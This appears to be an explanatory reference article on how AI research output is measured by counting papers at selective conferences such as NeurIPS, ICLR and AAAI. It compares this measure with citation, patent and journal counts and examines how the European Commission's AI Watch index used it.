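# Conference participation as a measure of frontier AI research, and what it misses

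## What does it mean to measure frontier AI research by conference participation?

Conference participation is a common measure of how much advanced artificial intelligence (AI) research a country, university or company does. Analysts choose a few selective international conferences, count the accepted papers from each country or organisation, and treat a high count as a sign of leading-edge work. AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service, has used this measure. In *AI Watch Index 2021*, Righi, Pineda León and colleagues (2022) counted "frontier research publications at top AI conferences" alongside patents when they compared the European Union with the United States and China.

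People can participate in a conference in several ways, and they use "frontier research" to mean at least three things that only partly overlap.

### How an AI conference works

In most sciences, researchers publish their main results in journals and go to conferences to talk about them. Computer scientists send much of their best work to conferences instead. The organisers recruit other researchers to judge full-length papers (peer review), reject most of them and publish the rest in a collection called the proceedings. A paper in the proceedings carries roughly as much weight as a good journal article does in biology. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) strongly criticise how these conferences have changed, but still call them the "primary venues for disseminating cutting-edge research" in AI.

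Three conferences come up in almost every count. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in Denver in 1987 with about 600 scientists and 90 papers. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) counts 7,896 papers in the main track, the principal and most selective stream, of the fortieth edition in December 2026. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers the whole branch of AI in which programs learn from data. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers for its July meeting in Seoul. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the youngest. The encyclopedia entry *International Conference on Learning Representations* says that Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, founded it in 2012. Its organisers have conducted peer review publicly from the start.

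NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for the full text and 24 September as the date for decisions. Authors uploaded up to nine pages of main text, with their names removed, to OpenReview, a website that handles the reviewing. They could also post the paper publicly as a preprint, and reviewers were told not to look for it. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) froze the list of authors at an earlier deadline, 4 May, but let authors reorder their names even after acceptance. If a measure credits each paper to the first-named author's institution, the credited institution could therefore change after acceptance.

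NeurIPS relies on volunteers to review papers, many of whom have their own papers under review. In 2025 the conference needed 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, and 199 senior area chairs above them, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewers score each paper and write comments. The authors can reply in up to 10,000 characters per review, but they may not revise the paper. The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper among themselves, and the area chair settles on a decision with a senior area chair. The programme chairs, who run the whole process, re-examine many of the unusual cases. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.5%.

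An acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reported a rate of 27.4%, or 5,355 accepted papers out of 19,525 valid submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 of those, many presumably after seeing poor reviews, and the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, about 39% were accepted.

After acceptance, the authors prepare a final version with one extra page and a statement of who funded the work, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews. Someone must then present the paper in person. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists a main site in Sydney and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris. If nobody turns up at any of them, the organisers may revoke the acceptance. Most authors present a poster, standing beside it for a few hours and explaining the work to whoever stops. A few give a talk, known as an oral. By then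 seven months have passed since submission, and Chen and colleagues argue that AI results often become outdated in less time.

### What counts as taking part

A person can participate in one of these conferences by buying a ticket, submitting a paper, having it accepted, giving a talk, or helping to review and organise. The number of participants, and often their distribution across countries, depends on which of these is counted.

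Conference attendance depends on money, visas and distance as well as research. ICLR (2026) counted 377 participants from Brazil at ICLR 2026 in Rio de Janeiro, more than from Canada or Switzerland. A published paper also does not guarantee that an author attended. ICML's 2026 call for papers, as reposted by DataFunTalk in *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*, made in-person attendance optional for authors with accepted papers.

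Submission counts would show how much research each country attempts, but a submission is weak evidence of quality. Outsiders also cannot fully count NeurIPS submissions, because a rejected paper becomes public only if its authors request it within two weeks of the decision.

Talks are much more selective, but they have the opposite problem, which is that there are too few of them. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* shows 223 orals at ICLR and 5,117 posters, so orals were about 4% of accepted papers. Most countries that do AI research therefore have a handful of talks or none, and two or three papers can move a small country far up or down the ranking from one year to the next.

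Reviewing and organising are some evidence of a researcher's standing, though weaker than they used to be. NeurIPS reported that in 2025 it had to recruit more of its area chairs from self-nominated candidates, and that more of its area chairs were new to the role. The reviewers of any given paper also remain anonymous.

That leaves accepted papers, which most indicators count. The record is public and complete, each paper lists its authors and their institutions, and every paper has passed the same kind of review. Research institutes also describe their own presence by counting accepted papers. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, or MCML (2026), announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, with 94 in the main track and 16 in workshops, the smaller and more informal meetings that run alongside it. Anyone counting papers therefore has to decide which ones to include. Comparing MCML's total of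 110 with another institute's main-track count would overstate MCML's presence by 17%.

### Three meanings of "frontier research"

AI Watch adopted the definition that is easiest to work with, which is that frontier research is whatever the most selective conferences publish. A count of accepted papers cannot be far wrong under this definition, because acceptance is what makes a paper frontier research. The only remaining questions are which conferences to include and how to divide the credit.

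People who follow the AI industry usually use "frontier research" to mean work that advances the most capable existing models, regardless of where it appears. Such work might find a better way to train these models or a cheaper way to run them.

In a broader sense, frontier AI research is the most advanced work anywhere in AI, published or not. It includes a theorist's new proof as well as a company engineer's best idea, recorded only in an internal document. Most people would probably say this is what they want to know about, and it is the hardest to observe.

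A paper can count as frontier research by the standard of venue but not by the industry's. At the opening of its December meeting, NeurIPS (2026) gave a Best Paper award to N. Alex Cayco-Gajic and Arthur Pellegrino for a new way of comparing neural networks. Two networks can solve the same task but organise information differently inside, and common methods of comparison can miss this. The new method detects the difference by measuring distances along the curved surfaces on which each network's internal states lie. The paper clearly meets the standard of venue, since the programme chairs chose four Best Papers in the main track from about 85 candidates, out of nearly 8,000 papers. It does not meet the industry's standard, because the method is designed for understanding networks rather than building stronger models, though it may help someone build one eventually.

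*Nemotron-Cascade*, another of the year's Best Papers, covers how to train a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, on tasks as different as writing code and following instructions. This is far closer to what the industry means by frontier AI research, but an analyst counting papers would count the two papers equally.

These different meanings matter mainly when people mix them up, as when an analyst counts frontier research by venue and a minister or journalist takes the result to show who builds the best models.

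### What a proxy is, and how it can fail

A proxy is something countable that people measure in place of something they cannot measure directly. For example, economists have used the brightness of a country's lights at night, seen from satellites, as a rough guide to its output where official statistics are poor. This works as long as brightness and output rise and fall together. Accepted papers can serve as a proxy for work on the most capable models, or for the most advanced work of any kind, but they can mislead in three ways.

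**The proxy covers too little.** A count of main-track papers leaves out good research released elsewhere, and sometimes research presented at the same conference. NeurIPS (2026) invited researchers to present 88 journal articles at its December conference, including one on DINOv3, a large computer-vision model from Meta. An analyst who counts only the main track would miss these articles, but they equal only about 1% of the main track, so leaving them out hardly changes a national total. Work that companies never submit to anyone is a more serious omission. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of it there is, and there is no reason to expect it to be spread evenly across countries, so omitting it could distort a ranking.

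Measuring frontier AI research by conference participation also counts work that isn't frontier AI research. The NeurIPS call for papers invited work on neuroscience, sustainability, the social sciences and tools for artists, as well as core machine learning. Sokolov and Kogan searched the accepted papers and found 272, or 3.4% of the main track, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They found 22 on GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast.

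It is easy to read too much into those shares, because a paper on optimisation theory may do more for the next generation of models than a dozen papers on agents, and nobody can rank all 7,896 papers by how much they will matter. The figures do show that a country could move up the table by producing excellent neuroscience. That is an error if "frontier research" means only work on the most capable models, but much of that work belongs in the count if the term covers advanced AI research of every kind.

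When people have a reason to raise a measure, they change what they do, and the measure stops tracking what it used to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A mayor who is paid according to the brightness of the city, for example, will buy lamps.

Chen and colleagues think something similar has happened in AI. They used publication records from the CSRankings database to divide the number of papers in each field by the number of academic staff, counting someone who works in several fields as a fraction of a person in each. In AI, the result doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers per person a year, over twice the figure for other parts of computer science. They attribute the rise to pressure to publish. That pressure is real, but the calculation cannot show that it caused the rise, because professors with more students or more co-authors in industry would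 also appear on more papers without gaming anything.

The rules that conferences have had to write give more direct evidence. ICML warned that noisy review scores give authors a reason to submit more borderline papers and hope to get lucky, and it now asks anyone with several submissions to rank them, as a check on the reviewers. ICLR has gone further for 2027, limiting each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. NeurIPS has had to deal with fake reviewer accounts and with rings of authors and reviewers who secretly arranged favourable reviews.

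An accepted paper helps a student get a job and a professor get a grant, which is enough incentive to submit one. Few of these people were probably thinking about their country's ranking. But national rankings count the same papers, so whatever those incentives do to the total also affects the rankings. The remedies affect them too, since a cap on submissions can lower one country's count more than another's in a year when the research in both has stayed the same.

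## Why count conference papers instead of journal articles, citations or patents?

Most analysts who count conference papers know that people can game the counts and that the counts miss some work. They still use them, partly because conferences have advantages as a data source and partly because the usual alternatives have their own problems, some of which are worse in AI than in other sciences.

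### What conferences have going for them

The main advantage of conference papers is that reviewers have already judged them. A ministry official cannot read thousands of machine learning papers and pick out the good ones, but NeurIPS reviewers do roughly that every year. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China, gave this reason for using NeurIPS to find out where the best AI researchers come from and where they work. In its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, it argued that acceptance at a selective conference "strikes a good balance between the quantity and the quality" of papers.

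NeurIPS has stayed selective while growing quickly. It accepted 21.6% of 6,614 submissions in 2019, 25.7% of 10,411 in 2022, and about a quarter in 2025. The conference did not grow simply by accepting a larger share of submissions, though its standard may still have changed if the average submission became better or worse.

Conferences also review papers quickly and on a fixed schedule. Papers submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 received decisions in September. Journals have no fixed decision date, and an editor can send a paper back for revision several times, so publication often takes a year or more after submission. An analyst will therefore learn more about a country's recent research from the latest proceedings than from the latest journals.

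Conference proceedings are public and name every author and institution, so analysts can use them to track researchers' moves between employers as well as to count papers. Ilya Sutskever, for example, appears on a 2012 paper from the University of Toronto and a 2020 paper from OpenAI.

Finally, the same conferences take place every year under similar rules, and researchers from every country go through the same review. An analyst can therefore compare Canada with South Korea, or Canada now with Canada five years ago. Comparisons over time only work with shares, though. 100 NeurIPS papers were 7% of the total in 2019 but would have been less than 4% in 2022.

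### Do the breakthroughs appear there?

All this would matter much less if the most important work appeared elsewhere. One way to check is to look up where researchers published some of the results that led to today's AI models.

The usual starting point is *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which presented AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with considerably fewer errors than any earlier system. *Attention is All you Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei,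 Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that large models solve harder problems when their examples include the intermediate steps.

The table adds four other well-known results. NeurIPS was called NIPS until 2018.

| Result | What it contributed | First public version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Showed how well large neural networks recognise images | Slides, autumn 2012 | NIPS 2012 |
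| Transformer | The design behind most language models | Preprint, June 2017 | NIPS 2017 |
| GPT-2 | Showed that a model trained only to predict text could attempt many tasks | OpenAI technical report, February 2019 | None |
| Scaling laws | Formulas for how models improve with size, data and computing power | Preprint, January 2020 | None |
| GPT-3 | Learning a task from a few examples | Preprint, May 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 |
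| Chain-of-thought prompting | Better answers through intermediate steps | Preprint, January 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 |
| InstructGPT | Training a model on human ratings so that it follows instructions | OpenAI release and preprint, early 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | How to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data | Preprint, March 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 |

Six of the eight papers reached NeurIPS, a good record for a single conference, but none of them appeared there first. Even the AlexNet team had already shown its results, on slides that described the paper as "to appear in NIPS 2012". Wei and colleagues posted their preprint on 28 January 2022, ten months before the conference opened, and Brown and colleagues gave their talk on GPT-3 on 7 December 2020, more than six months after posting their preprint. Between 2012 and 2022, breakthroughs mostly ended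 up at conferences after first appearing elsewhere. An analyst who counts papers at the end of the year only needs them to end up there.

The reviewers could also recognise an important paper, at least in GPT-3's case. On NeurIPS's review page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the first reviewer calls it "a seminal paper".

Eight results are a small sample, and people remember these because they became famous. All eight concern neural networks, the specialty of NeurIPS, and a list of breakthroughs in robotics would look different. The newest is more than four years old. Seven of the eight came mainly from company labs, so the pattern will last only as long as companies keep publishing this kind of work.

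The table also gives little information about the typical conference paper. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, and three of them are in the table. A national count weights every paper equally, so a country could have produced all three and barely moved up the ranking.

### Citations

Citations seem to avoid that problem. Researchers cite the papers they build on, so the most useful papers should receive the most citations.

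MacroPolo considered counting citations and decided against it for four reasons. Survey papers, which summarise a field and report nothing new, collect huge numbers of citations because they are convenient to cite. A paper on a very narrow topic can collect many because there is nothing else to cite. Some researchers form "citation cartels", agreeing to cite one another. Researchers also tend to cite work they have heard of, which favours some groups over others for reasons that have little to do with quality.

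These criticisms are fair, but two of them also apply to conferences. NeurIPS has had its own rings of authors and reviewers trading favours, and MacroPolo accepts that reviewers have biases that hiding authors' names only partly removes. In AI, a more serious objection to citations is probably that they take time to accumulate. A paper published last month has almost none, however good it is.

MacroPolo also says that citation studies usually give China a substantially larger share of AI research than conference counts do. The difference grows when a study requires fewer citations for a paper to qualify, or includes more than about 100,000 papers. Both changes make a citation study more like a plain count of papers, so some of China's larger share probably reflects how much its researchers publish. The rest could be good Chinese work that never went to NeurIPS, so the gap alone doesn't show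 which method is wrong.

Citations have also been used to rank China behind the United States and Britain, as in a McKinsey h-index comparison cited in Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). A country has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the h-index favours countries that were strong early and underrates those that have improved quickly in the past few years.

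For judging research from five or ten years ago, citations are the better measure. Conference reviewers have a few months to predict which papers will be useful, whereas citations record what thousands of researchers later found useful. Citation counts would separate the transformer paper from the hundreds of others at the same conference, and would include the 2020 scaling-laws preprint, which a conference count misses. MacroPolo seems to have partly agreed at first. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) called NeurIPS "necessarily incomplete" as a guide to talent and said MacroPolo meant to add other measures, including citations, but the later methodology still relied on NeurIPS alone.

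### Patents

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a number of years. Governments have long collected patent statistics, and the records name the companies involved. Patents also cover industrial research that nobody writes up for a conference.

Patents suit AI badly, however, because most advances in AI are changes to software or the underlying mathematics, and Righi and colleagues point out that software innovations usually can't be patented. They conclude that publications are a more appropriate measure of technical progress in AI than patents. None of the ideas in the table above needed a patent to spread, and a patent count would miss a team that published a better training method without filing for a patent.

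Governments can also raise patent counts through subsidies. AI Watch counted patent applications, whether or not they were granted, and China led by a wide margin. *R2*, the European Commission's web page for this indicator, cautions readers to consider that lead in light of the Chinese government's subsidies for AI patents since 2015. If the state covers part of the cost of an application, a company has a reason to file applications it would otherwise not have filed, and the count goes up without any more inventing. The Commission's news summary of the index (2022) called the result "an inflation of patents".

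Righi and colleagues support the point about quality with earlier studies of Chinese patents in general. These studies found that the patents took longer to attract citations, a sign of lower value, and that a large share of the citations came from the same applicant or from within China. The patents also made fewer claims (the separate points an applicant wants protected), and some described the invention less fully. This is decent evidence that a Chinese application was worth less on average than an American one, but not that the Chinese total was meaningless. China still counts as a leading AI power in the index, with more than 9,000 organisations drawn into the field through patenting.

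Subsidies make patent counts hard to compare across years as well as countries. In 2021 the Chinese government said it would reconsider the subsidies. The Commission expected that this might reduce the number of applications and improve their quality, but that new rules for examining AI patents might raise the number again. Neither change in the number would be much evidence of how good Chinese research was.

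The choice between patents and papers greatly affects the rankings. In AI Watch's scores, China came first for patents and third for conference papers, while the EU came fifth for patents and second for papers. The Commission trusted papers more, and they also gave the EU the better rank. Its argument about software is still sound, and an analyst with no stake in Europe could make the same one.

Patents are still better for some questions, such as which firms are trying to turn AI into products, or who is inventing new chips and robots. Companies file most of the patents in the AI Watch data, while universities and research institutes write most of the conference papers.

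### Journals and publication totals

In most sciences, a count of research would start with journals. In AI, it would miss much of the best work, which computer scientists send to conferences, and include the rest late. Journal papers can be longer than a nine-page conference paper, and journal reviewers can ask for new experiments and check the revised version. Researchers in medicine or biology also tend to publish in journals when they use AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, appeared in *Nature*. Journals are probably the better source for AI applied to other sciences.

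Another option is to count AI papers from journals, conferences and workshops together. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) does this using OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million research outputs, which labels papers by topic. It counts papers labelled as AI or machine learning and divides the credit for each among its authors. China's share rose from less than 5% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, when the EU had 12.4% and the United States 12.0%.

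A count like this treats a paper at a minor workshop as equal to the transformer paper, and Hung acknowledges that volume does not capture quality. It can also differ greatly from a conference count. Science|Business, a research policy news service, noticed this when AI Watch described China's record in scientific publications as "modest" based on papers at top conferences. China had produced 22.4% of the world's peer-reviewed AI publications in 2019, more than either the EU or the United States.

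The totals also change in ways that are hard to explain by research alone. In Hung's figures, China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, then more than doubled by 2025. Yet between 2010 and 2015, China's share of presentations at one leading AI conference rose from 12.1% to 20.5%. Chinese researchers may have been writing fewer weak papers and more strong ones, or the database may have covered fewer Chinese publications in some years than in others. A conference count avoids uneven coverage because the full list of papers is known.

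Totals better measure how widely a country does AI research. In Hung's data, India's share grew from 1.1% in 2000 to 9.8% in 2025, which suggests that many more people there can now do this kind of work, whether or not they publish at NeurIPS. That may be the more useful number for a government planning university courses.

### How the measure entered policy analysis

That comparison uses AAAI, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which covers AI more broadly than NeurIPS. The figures come from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, a government research institute that counted AAAI presentations by country from 2010 to 2015. A presentation with several authors could be counted more than once.

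Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, brought these figures to a much wider audience in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Ding built his AI Potential Index to compare the AI capabilities of China and the United States in hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. For each of these four parts, he converted one or more statistics into shares of the world total and averaged them. A country's score out of 100 is the average of the four parts.

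The research part averaged two statistics: a country's share of the world's AI experts and its share of the AAAI presentations in 2015. China had 13.1% and 20.5%, which average to 16.8. The United States had 26.2% and 48.4%, which average to 37.3. After adding the other parts, Ding arrived at 17 for China and 33 for the United States.

AAAI presentations therefore made up an eighth of each score. If China had matched the American share at AAAI, its total would have risen by only about three and a half points, so the index did not depend heavily on that conference. Ding called the index a first estimate and warned that figures from 2015 might not describe the field in 2018. The figures soon went out of date. In *Analysis of international conference trends*, a later study from the same Japanese institute, Kamada noted that presentations by Chinese researchers had been increasing rapidly since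 around 2016, and by AAAI's 2020 conference more first authors worked in China than in the United States.

People find conference counts attractive because they offer some evidence of quality, and Ding also used the AAAI figures this way. China had already passed the United States in the number of articles on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, but a sceptic could argue that most of them were probably poor. Ding answered that Chinese researchers also gave a fifth of the presentations at AAAI, a leading conference whose reviewers had rejected many other papers.

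Analysts soon moved from counting papers at AAAI to tracing authors at NeurIPS. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) used the careers of NeurIPS authors to estimate how many researchers the United States would lose if it cancelled the visas of Chinese students. According to MacroPolo, an early count of this kind by Ding found that 14% of researchers who had talks at NeurIPS in 2017 were of Chinese origin, but only 1% worked at Chinese institutions. Two years earlier, those institutions had accounted for a fifth of the presentations at AAAI. The figures are compatible, because NeurIPS selects a tiny fraction of its papers for talks and the two conferences attract different work. But an official who saw only one of them would have thought China was either nowhere near the frontier, if the figure came from NeurIPS, or already a strong competitor, if it came from AAAI.

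## How did the European Commission's AI Watch use the measure?

The European Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018 to follow the development of AI in Europe. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, carries out most of its work. AI Watch's 2021 index contains 22 indicators on subjects including robotics start-ups and university places. Two of them, R1 and R2, rely on conference papers to measure how much AI research and development each part of the world does. They are the clearest official example of the measure because the Centre published its method and drew conclusions about Europe's economy from the results.

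### How the Centre collected the data

Official statistics have no category for AI, because companies in almost any industry can develop or use it. The Centre therefore built its own map of the field from documents. *The AI Techno-Economic Segment Analysis* (De Prato, López Cobo and colleagues, 2019) describes how an early version worked.

AI Watch first gathered research articles from ten leading AI conferences, patent applications from a European Patent Office database, research projects from the EU's public register of the work it funds, and company descriptions from business directories such as Crunchbase. It then searched this text for words from a dictionary of AI terms and kept the documents that matched. If it applied this filter to conference papers too, as its description suggests, a paper accepted by NeurIPS could still be excluded because its abstract lacked the dictionary's terms.

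From each remaining document they extracted the organisations behind it, which for a paper means the authors' employers. They tidied the names and recorded each organisation's location. The Centre calls these organisations "players". A player can be a company, a research institute or a government body. A university counts as one player, however many of its departments publish. The 57,722 documents for 2009–2018 gave 34,009 players.

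The Joint Research Centre leaves EU-funded projects out when it compares the EU with other parts of the world, because it has no matching data on American or Chinese grants. Its 2021 policy brief *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape*, which uses the same data as the index, lists 5,932 EU players without the projects and another 5,402 that appear only because of them. Only 8% of the organisations in those projects had any other AI activity on record, so including them would have made the EU look far larger than it was.

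### Counting players and counting activity

For each area, R1 is the number of players that take part in AI research and development, with separate figures for papers and patents. A university with one conference paper in twelve years adds as much to R1 as a university with 500.

R2 measures how much the players do. If *n* players take part in an activity, such as writing a paper or filing a patent, each receives 1/*n* of the credit. The Centre adds up the credit of all the players in an area, then scales the totals to between 0 and 1, separately for papers and patents. It divides the credit among organisations, not people, so if nine authors at one university write a paper with one author at another, each university gets half.

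Suppose that there are only three papers in the world:

- An American university writes Paper A alone.
- An American company and a German university write Paper B.
- The same German university writes Paper C with a French university and a Chinese one.

| Area | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Total credit | R2 score | Players (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
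| EU | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1 |

The United States and the EU tie on R1, but the United States leads on R2. The credit adds up to three, the number of papers, so no paper counts twice.

Each score in the table is a total divided by the largest total. Righi and colleagues do not give their formula for this step, but they clearly expect the leader to score 1, since they point out that Spain cannot be the world leader in EU-funded projects with a score below 1. The leader was the UK. For a similar indicator of regional activity, De Prato and colleagues subtracted the smallest value before dividing, which always gives the last-placed area a score of 0. In the example, that would lower the EU's score to 0.71 and China's to 0, even though a Chinese university helped write one of the three papers. The two formulas give nearly the same scores if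 the last-placed area published very little, as was probably the case in the real data.

Either way, the scaled scores don't show the number of papers. A reader can see that one area scored half as much as another, but not whether the gap was 50 papers or 5,000.

### What the index found

For 2009–2020, the United States had the highest R2 score for conference papers, about twice the EU's. The EU came second, followed by China and the UK, and the remaining areas had fairly similar scores. For patents, China came first and the EU fifth, with the United States, South Korea and Japan between them.

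On R1, however, the EU had about as many players publishing at the top conferences as the United States. If it had as many players but half the activity, its average player must have been about half as active. Perhaps Europe's leading universities published less than America's, or Europe had more institutions with only one or two papers each. Output did vary widely within Europe. In the 2009–2018 data, players in the English region that includes Oxford averaged 15.5 papers each, while those in the western part of inner London averaged 4.2.

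The number of players was also small. The Joint Research Centre found 75 players in Germany and 59 in France with a paper at a top conference between 2009 and 2020, the two highest figures in the EU. A few universities publishing for the first time could noticeably change a country's R1.

Britain's departure from the EU also affected the results. Righi and colleagues counted the EU as its 27 remaining members for the whole period, although the UK belonged to it for eleven of the twelve years. De Prato and colleagues had included the UK, and in their figures the EU had 34% of the world's players in frontier research, ahead of the United States with 27.4% and China with 9.3%. Excluding the UK probably explains most of the change from a clear lead to a tie. On R2, the EU would have come second even with the UK included, because the UK scored less than the EU, which had only half the American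 score.

### From papers to competitiveness

AI Watch used these results to judge Europe's economic prospects. Righi and colleagues considered papers a more reliable sign of progress in AI than patents, and called the EU's position in papers "a crucial point for future innovativeness and competitiveness". They added that readers should bear in mind the EU's low patenting.

The weak step is from research to business. A country can publish excellent papers while companies elsewhere turn the ideas into products, and the index contains some evidence that this was happening to the EU. Only 43 EU companies both specialised in AI and filed AI patents, compared with 233 in the United States and 226 in China. The United States also had the highest share of companies among the players that published at top conferences. Righi and colleagues expected this to keep the country competitive, since a company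 that does research can more easily use it. In Spain, Portugal, Poland and Slovenia, every player that published was a research institute. If Righi and colleagues are right about the value of company research, a European paper was a weaker sign of future competitiveness than an American one.

Righi and colleagues had a second argument for optimism, based on collaboration. They scored each area by how often it lies on the shortest chain of collaborations between two other areas. For conference papers, only the United States and the EU scored above zero. They took this as a sign of influence and a likely future advantage, because new ideas often come from exchanging knowledge. But they treated the EU as a single point in the network. When they scored the member states separately, none was very central, although Germany did better than the rest. Merging 27 countries pools their foreign partners,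 which tends to make the EU look central even if no single country is.

The index's abstract suggests that the EU is closer to the United States and China than people often think, but its conclusions describe the EU as "still far from the US and China".

### Which publications did it count?

Righi and colleagues describe the publications behind R1 and R2 in several ways. In the passage on R1, they write that frontier research is "proxied by participation in international AI conferences". Elsewhere they refer to articles at top AI and robotics conferences. In the index's indicator fact sheets, they define frontier research as "publication in top AI journals and conferences".

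The mention of journals is probably an error or a leftover from an earlier plan. Righi and colleagues took the fact sheets from a previous report and updated them where they thought it necessary. The 2021 brief, which describes the same dataset, lists conference articles as the only research publications in it. If journals did count, R2 would not measure conference participation alone, and the ranking might have been different.

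The inclusion of robotics may have had more effect. According to the Joint Research Centre, autonomous robotics made up 7.4% of the EU's AI activity, compared with a world average of 2.1%, and the EU concentrated on it 26 times as heavily as China. These figures combine papers with patents and companies. China has so many patents that everything else makes up a smaller share of its activity, so the difference in research alone was probably much smaller. Even so, counting robotics conferences probably helped the EU against China. It would have done little to close the gap with the United States, which had 41.7% of the world's autonomous robotics activity to the EU's 22%, roughly the same two-to-one ratio as in conference papers overall.

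Each fact sheet has a space for "known limitations". Righi and colleagues warned there that the indicator counting all AI players ignores how important each player is, and they referred readers to the indicators of research activity. They left the space blank for both R1 and R2, although R1 also ignores how important each player is. For R2, they could have mentioned that every paper has the same weight, that the result depends on the choice of conferences, and that companies do not publish all their research.

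They could also have mentioned that the Centre credits an organisation's activity to the place where it is located, whoever owns it. Belgium, for instance, appeared to be one of the EU's most active countries in connected and automated vehicles, mainly because of Intel, an American chipmaker. That work should count as Belgian if the measure is meant to show where research happens, but not if it is meant to show who controls it.

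### Twelve years in one score

R1 and R2 each give one figure for the whole period from 2009 to 2020. This evens out unusual years, which helps with small countries, but hides whether a country was rising or falling.

If one country publishes 100 papers every year from 2009 to 2020, and another publishes 10 in 2009 and then increases its output by 15 papers each year, the first ranks higher on total papers, with 1,200 to 1,110. But in 2020 the second country publishes 175 papers, 75% more than the first.

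China rose rapidly in Kamada's AAAI figures, so its real path was closer to the growing country's. R2 still placed China third, behind the EU, in an index published in 2022. Three of the twelve years it counted came before AlexNet. The conferences grew quickly, so recent years contain more papers and have more weight in the total, but a country that improved late would still rank too low.

The Centre could have avoided this by charting conference papers over time, which would have shown policymakers whether the EU's second place was secure. It had recorded publication dates when it collected the articles, and its 2021 brief charted the number of AI companies over time, showing that China overtook the EU in 2016.

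### The Centre's later reports

In 2022 the Joint Research Centre extended its method from AI to digital technology as a whole. *A policy oriented analytical approach to map the digital ecosystem (DGTES)* (Calza, Dalla Benetta and colleagues, 2022) again linked players to their activities. The Centre's *DGTES keywords list 2022* covers 15 areas of digital technology. Experts searched policy documents by hand to find suitable terms for these areas.

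*Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025) used the resulting dataset to study generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It ranked China first and the EU second for academic papers on the subject.

However, the EU came third by number of players, with 7% of the world total, behind China with 60% and the United States with 12%. As with R1 and R2, one result counts organisations and the other counts output. A few hundred productive universities could easily give the EU a higher rank for papers than for players.

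Patents probably lower the EU's share of players too, because an organisation that files one counts as a player. Abendroth Dias and colleagues counted more than 149,000 activities in generative AI and over 120,000 patent filings. If both totals come from the same records, about four-fifths of the activities were patent filings. The EU accounted for 2% of patent filings and China for 80%, so the EU would look small in almost any overall total, however much its researchers published.

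Abendroth Dias and colleagues do not specify which papers they counted. They call them "academic publications" or "research publications" and refer readers to Calza and colleagues for the method. The Joint Research Centre's data catalogue describes research activity as the publication of scientific articles, and mentions conference proceedings as a source of authors' affiliations. The count therefore probably includes conference papers, but the catalogue's description covers scientific articles in general, not just those from the most selective conferences.

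This makes the two rankings hard to compare. China was third for papers in the 2021 index and first in the 2025 report. Its research grew quickly in between, but the later report also covers a narrower subject and may include less selective publications. For the same reasons, the EU's second place in 2025 does not show that it had kept its second place at the top conferences. However, the later report charts the number of papers for each year up to 2023, so readers can see trends.

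Abendroth Dias and colleagues still treat the EU's rank in publications as a competitive advantage, though more cautiously than the 2021 index did. They warn that European start-ups receive far less venture capital than American ones, and note that the United States remains the centre of commercial generative AI despite having far fewer players than China.

They also found that investors outside the EU controlled 12% of the EU's generative AI players, and that American owners held about half of those. The Centre has since extended this work in *Digital Sovereignty Metrics*, a tool on Knowledge4Policy, the Commission's website for policy research. The tool, which the Centre last updated in June 2026, tracks where European countries depend on others for AI and other digital technologies, and where others depend on them. A country could rank high for conference papers and still depend on foreign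 companies for the AI models it uses.

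## Which conferences count?

There is no official list of the top AI conferences, so analysts choose their own. The Joint Research Centre counted papers from ten conferences, while MacroPolo used only one. The choice affects which subjects count as AI research, how much weight each gets, and sometimes which country ranks first.

### The lists in use

De Prato and colleagues name the Centre's ten conferences in an annex. They started from Google Scholar's ranking of AI venues and added suggestions from AI experts. Google Scholar ranks conferences by citations to their recent papers. A conference scores 100 if 100 of the papers it published in the past five years have at least 100 citations each. This favours large conferences, which have more papers that could reach the threshold. De Prato and colleagues do not name the experts or say how far down the ranking they went.

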